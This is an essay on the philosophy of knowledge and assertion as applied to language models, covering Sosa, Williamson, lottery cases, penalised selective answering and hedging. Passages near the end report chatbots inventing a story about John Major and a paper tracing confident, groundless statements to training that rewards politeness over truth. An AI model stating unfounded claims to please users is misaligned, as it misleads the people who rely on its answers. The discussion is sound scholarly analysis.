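Sosa compares a belief to an archer's shot. A shot is accurate if it hits the target, and it can also be skilful. If one gust of wind blows a skilful shot off course and another blows it back, the shot is both accurate and skilful, but skill isn't why it hits. A shot is apt when it is accurate because of the archer's skill, and a belief is apt when it is true because of the believer's competence. Sosa considers apt belief the basic grade of knowledge.

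This account explains why the answer about the chemist isn't knowledge. The model is competent at recalling what it has read, and its answer is true, but it is true because the two birthplaces happen to coincide. The answer about the treaty can be apt, since competence doesn't require a perfect record. An archer who misses one shot in five can still hit through skill on the other four. Sosa also accepts that an apt shot may be unsafe, for example when a gust that would have spoiled it nearly blew. So he can count the treaty answer as knowledge even if the same model would have given a different year on the next attempt, provided that competence explains why it was right this time.

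In *Knowing Full Well* (2011), Sosa compares an archer in a competition, who shoots when it is her turn, with Diana, a huntress who also has to decide which shots to take. Diana needs to judge her distance from the prey, the light, the wind and the state of her own arm. She may hit a deer through skill after badly misjudging the odds, or wisely take a good shot and miss. Her performance is fully apt only if she hits through skill and her shot is guided by a competent judgement that she would do so. Sosa calls the corresponding grade of knowledge "knowing full well".

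Selective answering has the same two parts, the answer and the decision to give it. Suppose two models recall facts equally well, but one answers everything while the other answers only when a good confidence signal passes the threshold. Both say "Paris", and both answers are apt. Only the selective model could be said to know full well, because the other would have answered however likely it was to be wrong. Engineers treat discrimination as a property of a signal, but on Sosa's account it is also part of a better kind of knowledge.

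Diana can also succeed by choosing not to shoot. A model that doesn't know Kalai's birthday still shows competence in selection if it declines to answer because it can tell that it has no information. The model that declines to name the river, by contrast, can recall the name but misjudges whether to answer.

A model can pass a cut-off without having selected well, since a cut-off that limits only the average error rate may let in doubtful answers. Moon's small models, which barely responded to the threshold, lacked much of the huntress's competence. GPT-5 mini showed some of it under the I-CALM prompt, when it withheld wrong answers much more often than right ones. When a separate program applies the cut-off, the competence belongs to the model and the program together, so the combined system, rather than the model alone, might know full well.

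Jennifer Lackey's objection to Sosa is a particular problem for language models. A visitor to Chicago asks a passer-by for directions to a famous tower and gets correct ones. Surely he now knows the way, but the success is due almost entirely to the passer-by. Nearly everything a language model can recall comes from what other people wrote, so most of the credit for answering "Paris" seems to belong to them. Sosa replies that a team's competence can produce a success, as when a pass in American football depends on both the thrower and the receiver, and that a member's share of the credit can be small. The model's share would be for retaining what reliable writers agree on and attaching it to the right question, which is what went wrong with the chemist.

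Another worry is that Diana's judgement about her shot could itself be well or badly chosen, as could her judgement about that judgement, and so on without end. Sosa stops the regress by requiring only that the first judgement be competent, so she doesn't also have to assess her ability to assess shots. He keeps the lower grade of knowledge for animals and small children, who plainly know things without estimating their own chances of being right.

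### Knowledge first

Williamson's *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) argues that decades of attempts to answer Gettier failed because they treated knowledge as belief plus other ingredients. Williamson holds that knowledge is a state of mind in its own right, and that a person can know only what is true. Seeing that it is raining and remembering that it rained are ways of knowing. He explains belief in terms of knowledge. Roughly, to believe something is to treat it as if one knew it, and a mere belief is a failed attempt at knowledge.

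On this view, we can settle the chemist's case by asking whether the model remembers that she was born in Basel, without identifying what else its correct answer would need to count as knowledge. It doesn't remember this, since it remembers only something about a violinist. It does remember that Paris is the capital of France, if it remembers anything. Williamson also accepts that knowledge requires safety, but he doesn't define knowledge in terms of safety, so an example like Temp isn't a counterexample to his view.

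Critics complain that Williamson's theory gives little help with hard cases, and the treaty is one. On his theory, the model knows the year if it is in the state of knowing it, which doesn't settle whether 80% is good enough. The theory also makes it harder to postpone the question of whether a language model has a mind. Williamson holds that knowing is a mental state, so a system without a mind knows nothing, however often it is right. A reliabilist can count the model's successes before settling whether it has mental states.

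### The lottery argument

Could an examiner require knowledge simply by raising the penalty? Suppose a fair lottery has N tickets and one winner, and a test asks whether ticket 1 will lose. "Yes" has a probability of 1 − 1/N of being right. It is worth giving when

1 − 1/N > L/(1 + L), which is the same as N > 1 + L.

Suppose a model is asked whether a particular lottery ticket will lose. For any finite penalty, "yes" is the best answer if the lottery is large enough. At a penalty of 9, the lottery needs more than 10 tickets, and at a penalty of 999, more than 1,000. Yet most philosophers deny that the ticket's holder knows, before the draw, that it will lose. If they are right, no finite penalty ensures that every correct answer worth giving counts as knowledge.

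Language models face lotteries of this kind. Suppose a model that has never read Kalai's birthday is asked whether it is 3 July, and all 365 dates are equally likely. "No" has a 364/365 probability of being correct, so it is worth giving at any penalty below 364. "No" is in fact correct, but the model has no more information about Kalai than it had when it picked his birthday at random.

High penalties can even favour the wrong answer. Suppose a lottery has a million tickets, and a newspaper misprints one result in 10,000. Someone who reads that her ticket has lost ordinarily knows it, on the strength of a report that is right with a probability of 0.9999. Before the draw, the probability that it would lose was 0.999999. At a penalty of 99,999, the threshold is 0.99999. The rule would let her answer from the odds alone but not from a newspaper with that error rate. (The two situations are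 separate, since after reading the report she has both kinds of evidence.)

Defenders of safety say that the ticket could easily have won, since only a few numbered balls would have had to fall differently. But a typesetter's finger could easily have slipped too, which would make the newspaper reader's belief unsafe as well. Robert Nozick's 1981 theory instead tests whether a belief is sensitive, meaning that the person would not have held it had it been false. The ticket holder's belief fails this test because she would expect to lose even if she held the winning ticket. The newspaper reader, however, would probably have read something else if the belief had been false. But sensitivity rules out too much. In Sosa's example, someone drops a bag of rubbish down a chute and believes that it will soon be in the basement. He seems to know this, even though he would still believe it if the bag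 had snagged.

Martin Smith instead asks whether an error would need explaining. An error in the newspaper would, because something must have gone wrong there, but the ticket's winning would not, because some ticket had to win. The same test separates a model's answers. If the capital of France turned out not to be Paris, someone would have to explain how so many texts came to be mistaken, whereas nothing would need explaining if Kalai's birthday did turn out to be 3 July. One difficulty is that a misprint rate of one in 10,000 can also be seen as normal for a newspaper.

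Other philosophers question the verdict on the lottery. John Hawthorne points out that people claim to know things that depend on their not winning. Someone on a low salary may say he knows he can't afford a safari this year, which implies that he won't win a large prize. If he doesn't know that he will lose, it is hard to see how he can know about the safari. David Lewis held that the standards for "know" depend on the conversation. On his view, people can truly say they know a poor gambler will never be rich, until someone mentions his lottery ticket. The chance of winning then becomes relevant, and the same words are no longer true. In some conversations, then, a person could count as knowing that a ticket will lose, but a penalty would still not make the difference.

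### Knowledge without confidence

High confidence may not be necessary for knowledge either. In 1966, Colin Radford described Jean, a French-speaking Canadian who insists that he knows no English history. Asked when Elizabeth I died, he says 1603 but thinks he is guessing. He learned the date long ago and has forgotten learning it. Radford concluded that Jean knows the date without believing it, because his answer comes from what he learned.

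Blake Myers-Schulz and Eric Schwitzgebel (2013) asked ordinary people about a similar case. Kate has studied hard for an exam, but she panics when time runs short and writes 1603 with no confidence that it is right. Most people said that she knew the date, and only a minority said that she believed it. David Rose and Jonathan Schaffer replied in the same year that "believe" can mean either having a belief consciously in mind or having it stored in memory. Kate believes the date only in the second sense, and people agree that she believes it when the question makes that sense clear. Others say that Jean and Kate have kept the information but don't know it while they are unsure.

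The model that declines to name the river is like Jean, except that it doesn't answer. Radford's reasoning would count it as knowing the name, provided that it learned the name and would give it for that reason. The repeated attempts matter because a single correct answer could be a lucky guess. When Moon made OLMo 3 answer the questions it had declined, some of its answers were right, but one forced answer per question can't show which of those the model had learned and which it had guessed.

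Forcing a model to answer doesn't always show what it knows. *Inside-Out* (2025), by Zorik Gekhman and colleagues, defines a model's knowledge of a fact by how well it ranks possible answers. The researchers score a set of right and wrong answers to a question, then calculate the share of right-wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher. Two right answers and three wrong ones make six pairs, so if the right answer scores higher in five of them, the result is 5/6. They measure external knowledge by scoring answers with the probabilities of their words, and internal knowledge by scoring them with a probe that reads the model's activations. If the internal result is higher, the difference is called hidden knowledge.

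In three open models, internal knowledge exceeded external knowledge by an average of 40% in relative terms. Sometimes the probe ranked the right answers above every wrong one, although the model had not produced a right answer in 1,000 attempts. The researchers had to supply the right answer before the probe could choose it, so these facts were harder to get from the model than the rarely given answers that Orgad and colleagues' probes picked out.

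Given that last detail, calling this "knowledge" is generous. Someone who can recognise a name on a list but could never have produced it knows something, though perhaps not the answer to the question. Jean's answer, 1603, came from his own memory, but here the researchers supply the answer and a probe they trained on labelled examples judges it. On Sosa's account, the model makes no attempt that could be apt. A reliabilist might say that the model and probe together have knowledge but the model alone does not.

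### Definitions for language models

Fierro and colleagues turn five philosophical definitions into conditions that researchers could test on a model. In each, the model "believes" a claim if it is highly confident in it compared with the alternatives:

| Definition | The model knows a claim if |
|---|---|
| True belief | it is true, and the model believes it, believes everything that follows from it and believes nothing that contradicts it |
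| Justified true belief | it is true, the model believes it, and the model can give a rationale or researchers can find one |
| Knowledge as its own kind | it is in the model's "knowledge bank" |
| Virtue | it is true, and the model believes it purely because it aims at the truth |
| Prediction | the model probably knows it and the relevant claims that follow from it |

They tested some of these definitions on Llama 3 8B, using the claim that platypuses are mammals. The model answered that platypuses are mammals and have fur. But it also answered that mammals don't lay eggs and that platypuses do, which implies that platypuses aren't mammals, so it failed the first definition. It passed the second because its step-by-step explanation was correct, and the last because most of its related beliefs were true.

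The failure is less clear than it looks. "Mammals don't lay eggs" is a loose generalisation, and many people who know about platypuses would agree with it. The requirement to believe everything that follows from what one knows is also far too strict for people, who don't meet it.

Some of Fierro and colleagues' definitions are a poor match for the philosophers they name. They attribute justified true belief to Nozick, who is known for replacing justification with sensitivity. Williamson's theory doesn't involve a store of sentences, and their most extreme reading, on which a model knows whatever it outputs, would let a model know falsehoods. They advise against using that definition.

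They also surveyed 105 people, of whom about half considered themselves philosophers and 36% computer scientists. The virtue definition was the most popular among philosophers, 62% of whom agreed with it, as did 57% of computer scientists. Justified true belief was accepted by 47% of philosophers and 57% of computer scientists. The groups differed over plain true belief, which 52% of computer scientists accepted and 49% of philosophers rejected. The "knowledge bank" was the least popular, with 84% of philosophers and 57% of computer scientists rejecting it, though this is weak evidence of how many would accept Williamson's actual view.

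| Question | Philosophers: yes | Philosophers: no | Computer scientists: yes | Computer scientists: no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do language models know things now? | 11% | 54% | 34% | 31% |
| Could they in theory? | 24% | 33% | 55% | 21% |

The remaining respondents were undecided or gave no clear answer. Only 22% of philosophers and 7% of computer scientists denied that non-human entities can know things, so most of the philosophers who answered "no" about current models did not believe that only people can know things. The 2024 survey asked about language models as a whole. A respondent who thought that a model knows the capital of France but not a birthday it has guessed would have had to give one answer for both.

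## Should a system answer only what it knows?

On a penalised test, "this lottery ticket will lose" can be the best answer even if the person giving it doesn't know it is true. Many philosophers would still object to someone saying it in conversation without knowing it, because they think people should assert only what they know.

Under the threshold rule, a system should answer when its chance of being right exceeds t. The knowledge rule, which Williamson defends, permits an assertion only if the speaker knows it to be true. The lottery answer satisfies the threshold rule but not the knowledge rule. The reverse can also happen, since a model may know a date and still have only a 0.95 chance of being right. At a penalty of 99, the threshold rule would then require it to decline, though the knowledge rule would permit an answer. The knowledge rule also never requires an answer, so a system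 that always declines complies with it.

### The case for the knowledge rule

Most of the evidence in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* comes from the way people talk. In 1942, G. E. Moore noticed that some sentences sound absurd although they could easily be true. "Dogs bark, but I don't know that they do" is one. By asserting that dogs bark, the speaker seems to present herself as knowing it, but she then denies that she does.

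Listeners also treat assertions as claims to knowledge. They can challenge almost any assertion with "How do you know?", and the speaker can't dismiss the challenge by replying that she never claimed to know. If she answers "I think so" or "probably", they take her to have withdrawn her original claim. When someone asks whether the museum is open, a person who isn't sure says "I don't know", even though the question was about the museum rather than about what that person knows.

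Further evidence for the knowledge rule is that many people find it wrong to state flatly that a particular lottery ticket will lose, however unlikely it is to win. Williamson's explanation is that nobody yet knows it will lose. He regards the rule as part of what makes something an assertion, much as the rules of chess make a game chess. On this view, asserting something without knowing it is like giving an order without the authority to do so.

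Matthew Weiner objected in 2005 that predictions are often acceptable without knowledge. Someone who looks at the sky and says "It'll snow tonight" hardly knows that it will. Weiner proposed that an assertion only has to be true, and used general principles of conversation to explain why lottery statements and Moore's sentences sound odd.

Jennifer Lackey argued in 2007 that an assertion only has to be reasonable for the speaker to believe, even if she doesn't believe it. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, illustrate this with a visitor to a glass walkway who has seen the inspection results and watched people cross safely, but still expects the glass to give way. On Lackey's account, she may say that the walkway is safe. On the usual view, she can't know that it is, because knowledge requires belief. Similarly, in selective answering, a program with a well-tested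 confidence signal can return an answer that the model would have declined to give, so the system has good grounds for the answer whether or not the model believes it.

The table compares the rules on four statements. In the second, a speaker repeats a false date from a normally reliable book. In the third, she says before a lottery draw that a particular ticket, one of 1,000, will lose, and it does.

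| Rule | "Paris is the capital of France" | Misprinted date | Lottery ticket | Lucky guess at a birthday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Yes | No | No | No |
| Truth | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, though the speaker lacks evidence |
| Reasonable belief | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Threshold at L = 9 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The last two rows match, so the threshold rule resembles Lackey's norm with a numerical standard for how much support is enough. The rows would differ if the penalty were 10,000, because the lottery answer would still be reasonable to believe but no longer worth giving.

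The misprint is the hardest case for Williamson, because the speaker seems to have done nothing wrong. He replies that she broke the rule but has a good excuse. Critics, including Lackey, think this reply is too easy, since one could defend almost any proposed rule with a similar excuse.

Lackey also denies that knowing something is always enough to justify saying it. In her example, a cancer specialist learns from a brief talk with a colleague that a patient has pancreatic cancer, and knows nothing else about the test results. The specialist knows the diagnosis, but Lackey thinks she shouldn't yet give it to the patient, who expects an expert to have examined the evidence. A language model that answers medical questions from memory is in much the same position, even when it's right.

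### Is an exam answer an assertion?

A student whose examiner has asked for a best guess can sensibly say, "1603, but I don't know that." The examiner already has the answer and won't rely on the student's. If the examiner asked "How do you know?", that would be another exam question, not a challenge to the student's right to speak. By these tests, an answer under an announced scoring rule isn't an ordinary assertion, and a student who guesses doesn't break the rule that one should assert only what one knows.

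Language models can recognise that saying something doesn't always mean vouching for it. Zheng and colleagues asked twelve models whether it made sense for an imaginary speaker, Robin, to say "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." Robin either asserted the whole sentence or read the first half aloud from a worksheet and added the second half as her own comment. Reading aloud raised the share of "yes" answers by an average of 53 percentage points when the models reasoned first and 40 when they didn't. For an ordinary sentence, the increases were only 6 and 15 points, respectively.

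Chatbot users usually haven't seen a scoring rule. As Kalai and colleagues remark, people guess more on exams than in everyday settings, and an open rubric lets a model make the same distinction. Suppose a developer states, in instructions hidden from the user, that a wrong answer loses 1 point, and the model is 55% sure of the right dose of a medicine. Answering earns 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.1 points on average, so the model gives the dose. The user sees a plain statement and reasonably assumes the system knows the dose.

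Sanford Goldberg's account of assertion fits this case well. He holds that the standard for proper assertion depends on what people in a conversation can reasonably take each other to believe about their needs and the information available. Knowledge may be the default standard, but less can be enough in a philosophy seminar. On this account, a rubric lowers the standard only if both sides know about it.

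### Acting on what one doesn't know

John Hawthorne and Jason Stanley extend the knowledge rule from speech to action. They hold that a person should treat something as a reason for acting only if she knows it. Suppose she has a ticket in a lottery with 10,000 tickets and a single prize of $5,000. She reasons that the ticket will lose and is therefore worthless, so she should sell it for a penny. This is clearly bad reasoning, because the ticket is worth 50 cents on average. Hawthorne and Stanley say her mistake was to treat the ticket's losing as settled when she didn't know it would lose.

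A gamble with good odds seems to count against the principle that a system should answer only what it knows. If an answer has a 0.8 chance of being right and the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point, answering earns 0.6 points on average. A system that declined because it didn't know the answer would give up those points.

Hawthorne and Stanley can reply that the reason for answering is that the answer is 80% likely to be right, rather than that it is right, and one can know this probability. Similarly, someone who takes an umbrella because rain has a probability of 0.7 may know that probability without knowing that it will rain. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the difficulty that people don't always know their own credences. A person may sensibly take the umbrella without forming any belief about the probability of rain.

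This difficulty is greater for language models. An overconfident model's answers are right less often than its confidence signal implies, so the model can't know that the signal is accurate. A designer who has tested the signal on similar questions may know how reliable it is. The principle then allows the system to bet on an answer it doesn't know, provided that somebody knows enough about the odds. Even then, Williamson would not allow the system to state the answer to a user without qualification.

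### Can a higher penalty take knowledge away?

Hawthorne and Stanley also accept the converse, that if a decision depends on whether something is true, knowing it is enough to make it a proper reason for acting. Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath defend similar principles. Surprisingly, these principles imply that if it would be wrong for someone to act on a claim, they don't know it.

Take the model from the previous section that gives the correct year for a minor treaty, with a 0.8 chance of being right. If it could treat the year as settled, answering would earn a certain point whatever the penalty. Its actual expected returns are:

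- at L = 1: 0.8 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.6
- at L = 9: 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1.0

At a penalty of 1, treating the year as settled leads to the right decision, so the model may know it. At a penalty of 9, it leads to the wrong decision, so by Fantl and McGrath's principle the model doesn't know the year. Its training, its evidence and the date of the treaty are the same in both cases. An answer with a 0.95 chance of being right passes this test at a penalty of 9 but fails at any penalty above 19. Any answer that is less than certain to be right fails at some finite penalty.

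Philosophers call this view pragmatic encroachment. Stanley defends a version in which whether a person knows something depends partly on what she stands to lose. This fits how people talk, since they often stop saying that someone "knows" a thing once a lot depends on it. But it also implies that two identical copies of a model, asked the same question under different rubrics, can differ in what they know. Outside a test, it is unclear whose losses matter. If a chatbot tells someone how many people an elevator holds, only the passengers bear the risk. If only the knower's own stakes count, it could follow that the chatbot knows the limit while the user it has just told doesn't.

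Philosophers who think knowledge doesn't depend on the stakes deny that knowing something is enough to justify acting on it. They say the model knows the year under both penalties, but needs more than knowledge to justify risking 9 points. Vollet argues in *Certainty and Assertion* that certainty varies with context and that assertion requires certainty. Raising the penalty could then remove the model's certainty without removing its knowledge. Keith DeRose argues instead that the word "know" has stricter standards in some conversations than in others. A speaker considering the larger penalty may correctly deny that the model "knows" the year, although nothing about the model has changed.

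Practical stakes can also override a rule about assertion without changing it. Kvanvig points out in *Norms of Assertion* that all sides accept that the rule is worth breaking if someone's life is at stake.

The threshold rule gives the same decision on all these views because it uses the 0.8 directly. The dispute matters more for how the reply is worded when the model declines. At a penalty of 9, "I don't know" is true if the penalty has removed the knowledge, but false if the model still knows the year and declines because the risk is too high. "I abstain", the reply in Moon's prompt, avoids this problem because it makes no claim about what the model knows.

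### Do language models assert anything?

The knowledge rule applies to a model's answers only if they are assertions, or close enough to them. Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued in 2024 that ChatGPT's output is "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, meaning that its producer is indifferent to whether it is true. They distinguish "hard" bullshit, which is intended to mislead the audience about what the speaker is doing, from "soft" bullshit, which isn't. They think ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind.

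Fisher (2024) argues that even the soft version is hard to apply to a machine without a mind, because such a machine may not count as saying anything, any more than the wind says "shhh" when it blows through trees. She therefore proposes a definition that doesn't require mental states, under which a model bullshits when it responds to a factual question with a claim it hasn't first assessed for truth.

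Under Fisher's definition, models can bullshit but don't have to. In October 2023, ChatGPT gave her a detailed story about the former British prime minister John Major falling into a pond in front of photographers. A month later, the same prompt produced a reply that there was no record of such an incident. It seemed to her that ChatGPT had begun to check its replies, though a single example can't establish that.

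A system that estimates its chance of being right and withholds doubtful answers assesses its answers before giving them, so by this definition it isn't bullshitting. The estimate has to carry some information, though, since a system that gave every question the same number wouldn't really be checking its answers. The original charge of bullshitting also relies heavily on the idea that developers design chatbots to sound convincing, which describes a model trained on human preferences better than one that loses points for every wrong answer.

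Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, thinks Fisher and others have answered the charge only partially or not on its own terms. He argues that the charge has implausible implications, and that a better account of an artefact's function would explain why it fails. He also thinks the word makes it harder to teach students to use these systems sensibly.

*The Polite Liar* (2025) takes the opposite approach and treats models' statements as assertions with all the usual commitments. Its example is a model that says "The meeting is at 3 PM" without access to a calendar. The user will rely on the time, and the statement presents the model as being in a position to know it. The paper attributes such statements to training on human feedback, which rewards politeness to users regardless of whether a statement is true.

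Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, denies that present models can assert. He argues that assertion, at its best, passes on knowledge through cooperation between speaker and listener. A cooperative speaker respects the listener by taking proper account of their goals and acting accordingly, and people owe respect in return to anyone who respects them in a joint activity. Since people owe no respect to a language model, he concludes that the model can't have been respecting them, and so its statements aren't assertions.

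A defender of chatbot assertion may reply that listeners can learn from a statement without any of this, just as an automatic airport announcement informs passengers as well as one made by an employee. Almotahari accepts that people can learn from models, but suggests that they may do so in the way they learn the time from a reliable clock. He also admits that his use of "assertion" is partly a choice of terminology. His argument therefore bears less on whether a model's answers are trustworthy than on what kind of trust is appropriate.

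In *Chatting with Bots*, Williams and Bayne (2024) draw on how assertion develops in children to classify chatbots as "proto-assertors", whose statements have some but not all of the features of assertion. They reject the idea that a chatbot merely asserts things on someone else's behalf, and the idea that its assertions are a fiction.

Models' judgments about other speakers give some indirect evidence. Zheng and colleagues described the evidence and beliefs of a speaker named Robin to the models and asked what she might say. Most models answered as though people assert what they believe, even against the evidence. If Robin had good evidence that a walkway was safe but believed it wasn't, they predicted she would say it wasn't. But when asked who might say "It's safe, but I don't believe that", many accepted the same Robin as a possible speaker, although they had ruled out her saying it.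 With reasoning switched on, this mismatch occurred in 27–58% of the relevant situations, depending on the model family.

The researchers conclude that models have learned Moore's paradox as a fact about certain sentences, not as a requirement on speakers. Some models usually mentioned Moore by name in their written reasoning. The experiment used "I don't believe" rather than "I don't know" and concerned an imaginary person, so it doesn't show whether models apply the knowledge rule to their own answers.

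### What can a listener infer?

A listener can learn from a system's answers without deciding whether it asserts anything. If she knows that the system answers only when it estimates its chance of being right at more than t, and that its estimates are accurate, then any answer she receives has a chance greater than t of being right. For the five questions in the first section, a system with a threshold of 0.75 would give two answers, with chances of 0.95 and 0.80 of being right. A listener who didn't know which answer had which chance should give each a probability of 0.875, the average.

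If the system stays silent, the listener can also infer that its chance of being right is at or below t. But if the system only keeps its average error rate below a limit, she can't draw either conclusion about a particular question. She also learns little if the system's threshold is far below her own. Suppose it answers above 0.5 and she needs 0.9. It would answer three of the five questions, with an average chance of 0.78 of being right, so she shouldn't act on any of them. She would miss the answer that was 95% likely to be right, because the system gave all three in the same plain form.

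### Would "probably" be better than silence?

A hedged answer can meet both rules. A system that says "The treaty was probably signed in 1648" claims only that the year is probable, not that it knows the year. If its confidence signal is well tested, it may be in a position to know that much. Hedging also removes the oddity of the lottery answers. Even if we know nothing about someone, we can properly say that their birthday is very unlikely to be 3 July.

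Hedging is especially useful when people would lose different amounts by acting on a wrong answer. Suppose two users want an answer that has a 0.8 chance of being right. Each would gain 1 point by acting on it if it is right. If it is wrong, one would lose 1 point by acting on it and the other would lose 9.

| Reply | User with a penalty of 1 | User with a penalty of 9 | Total expected points |
|---|---|---|---|
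| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A plain answer that both act on | 0.6 | −1.0 | −0.4 |
| "80% likely", which only the first acts on | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |

The hedged answer is better because it lets each user apply her own threshold. But the hedge has to be specific, because a bare "probably" could mean 0.55 or 0.9, and the second user couldn't tell whether to act. It must also be accurate. Wang and colleagues found that stated confidence can be far too high on hard questions, and an inflated "95% likely" attached to a wrong answer is a second false claim. Silence is better if the model is overconfident in this way, or if users tend to ignore the hedge and act on the answer anyway.

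Right-or-wrong marking doesn't reward models for hedging or abstaining. Penalising wrong answers can make abstaining worthwhile, but if the marker ignores the word "probably", a hedged answer still gets the same score as an unhedged one. A model could then add "probably" to every answer without changing its score, and users would soon learn to disregard the word. A test could prevent this by asking for a probability and marking it with a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, so that a misleading hedge also loses points.
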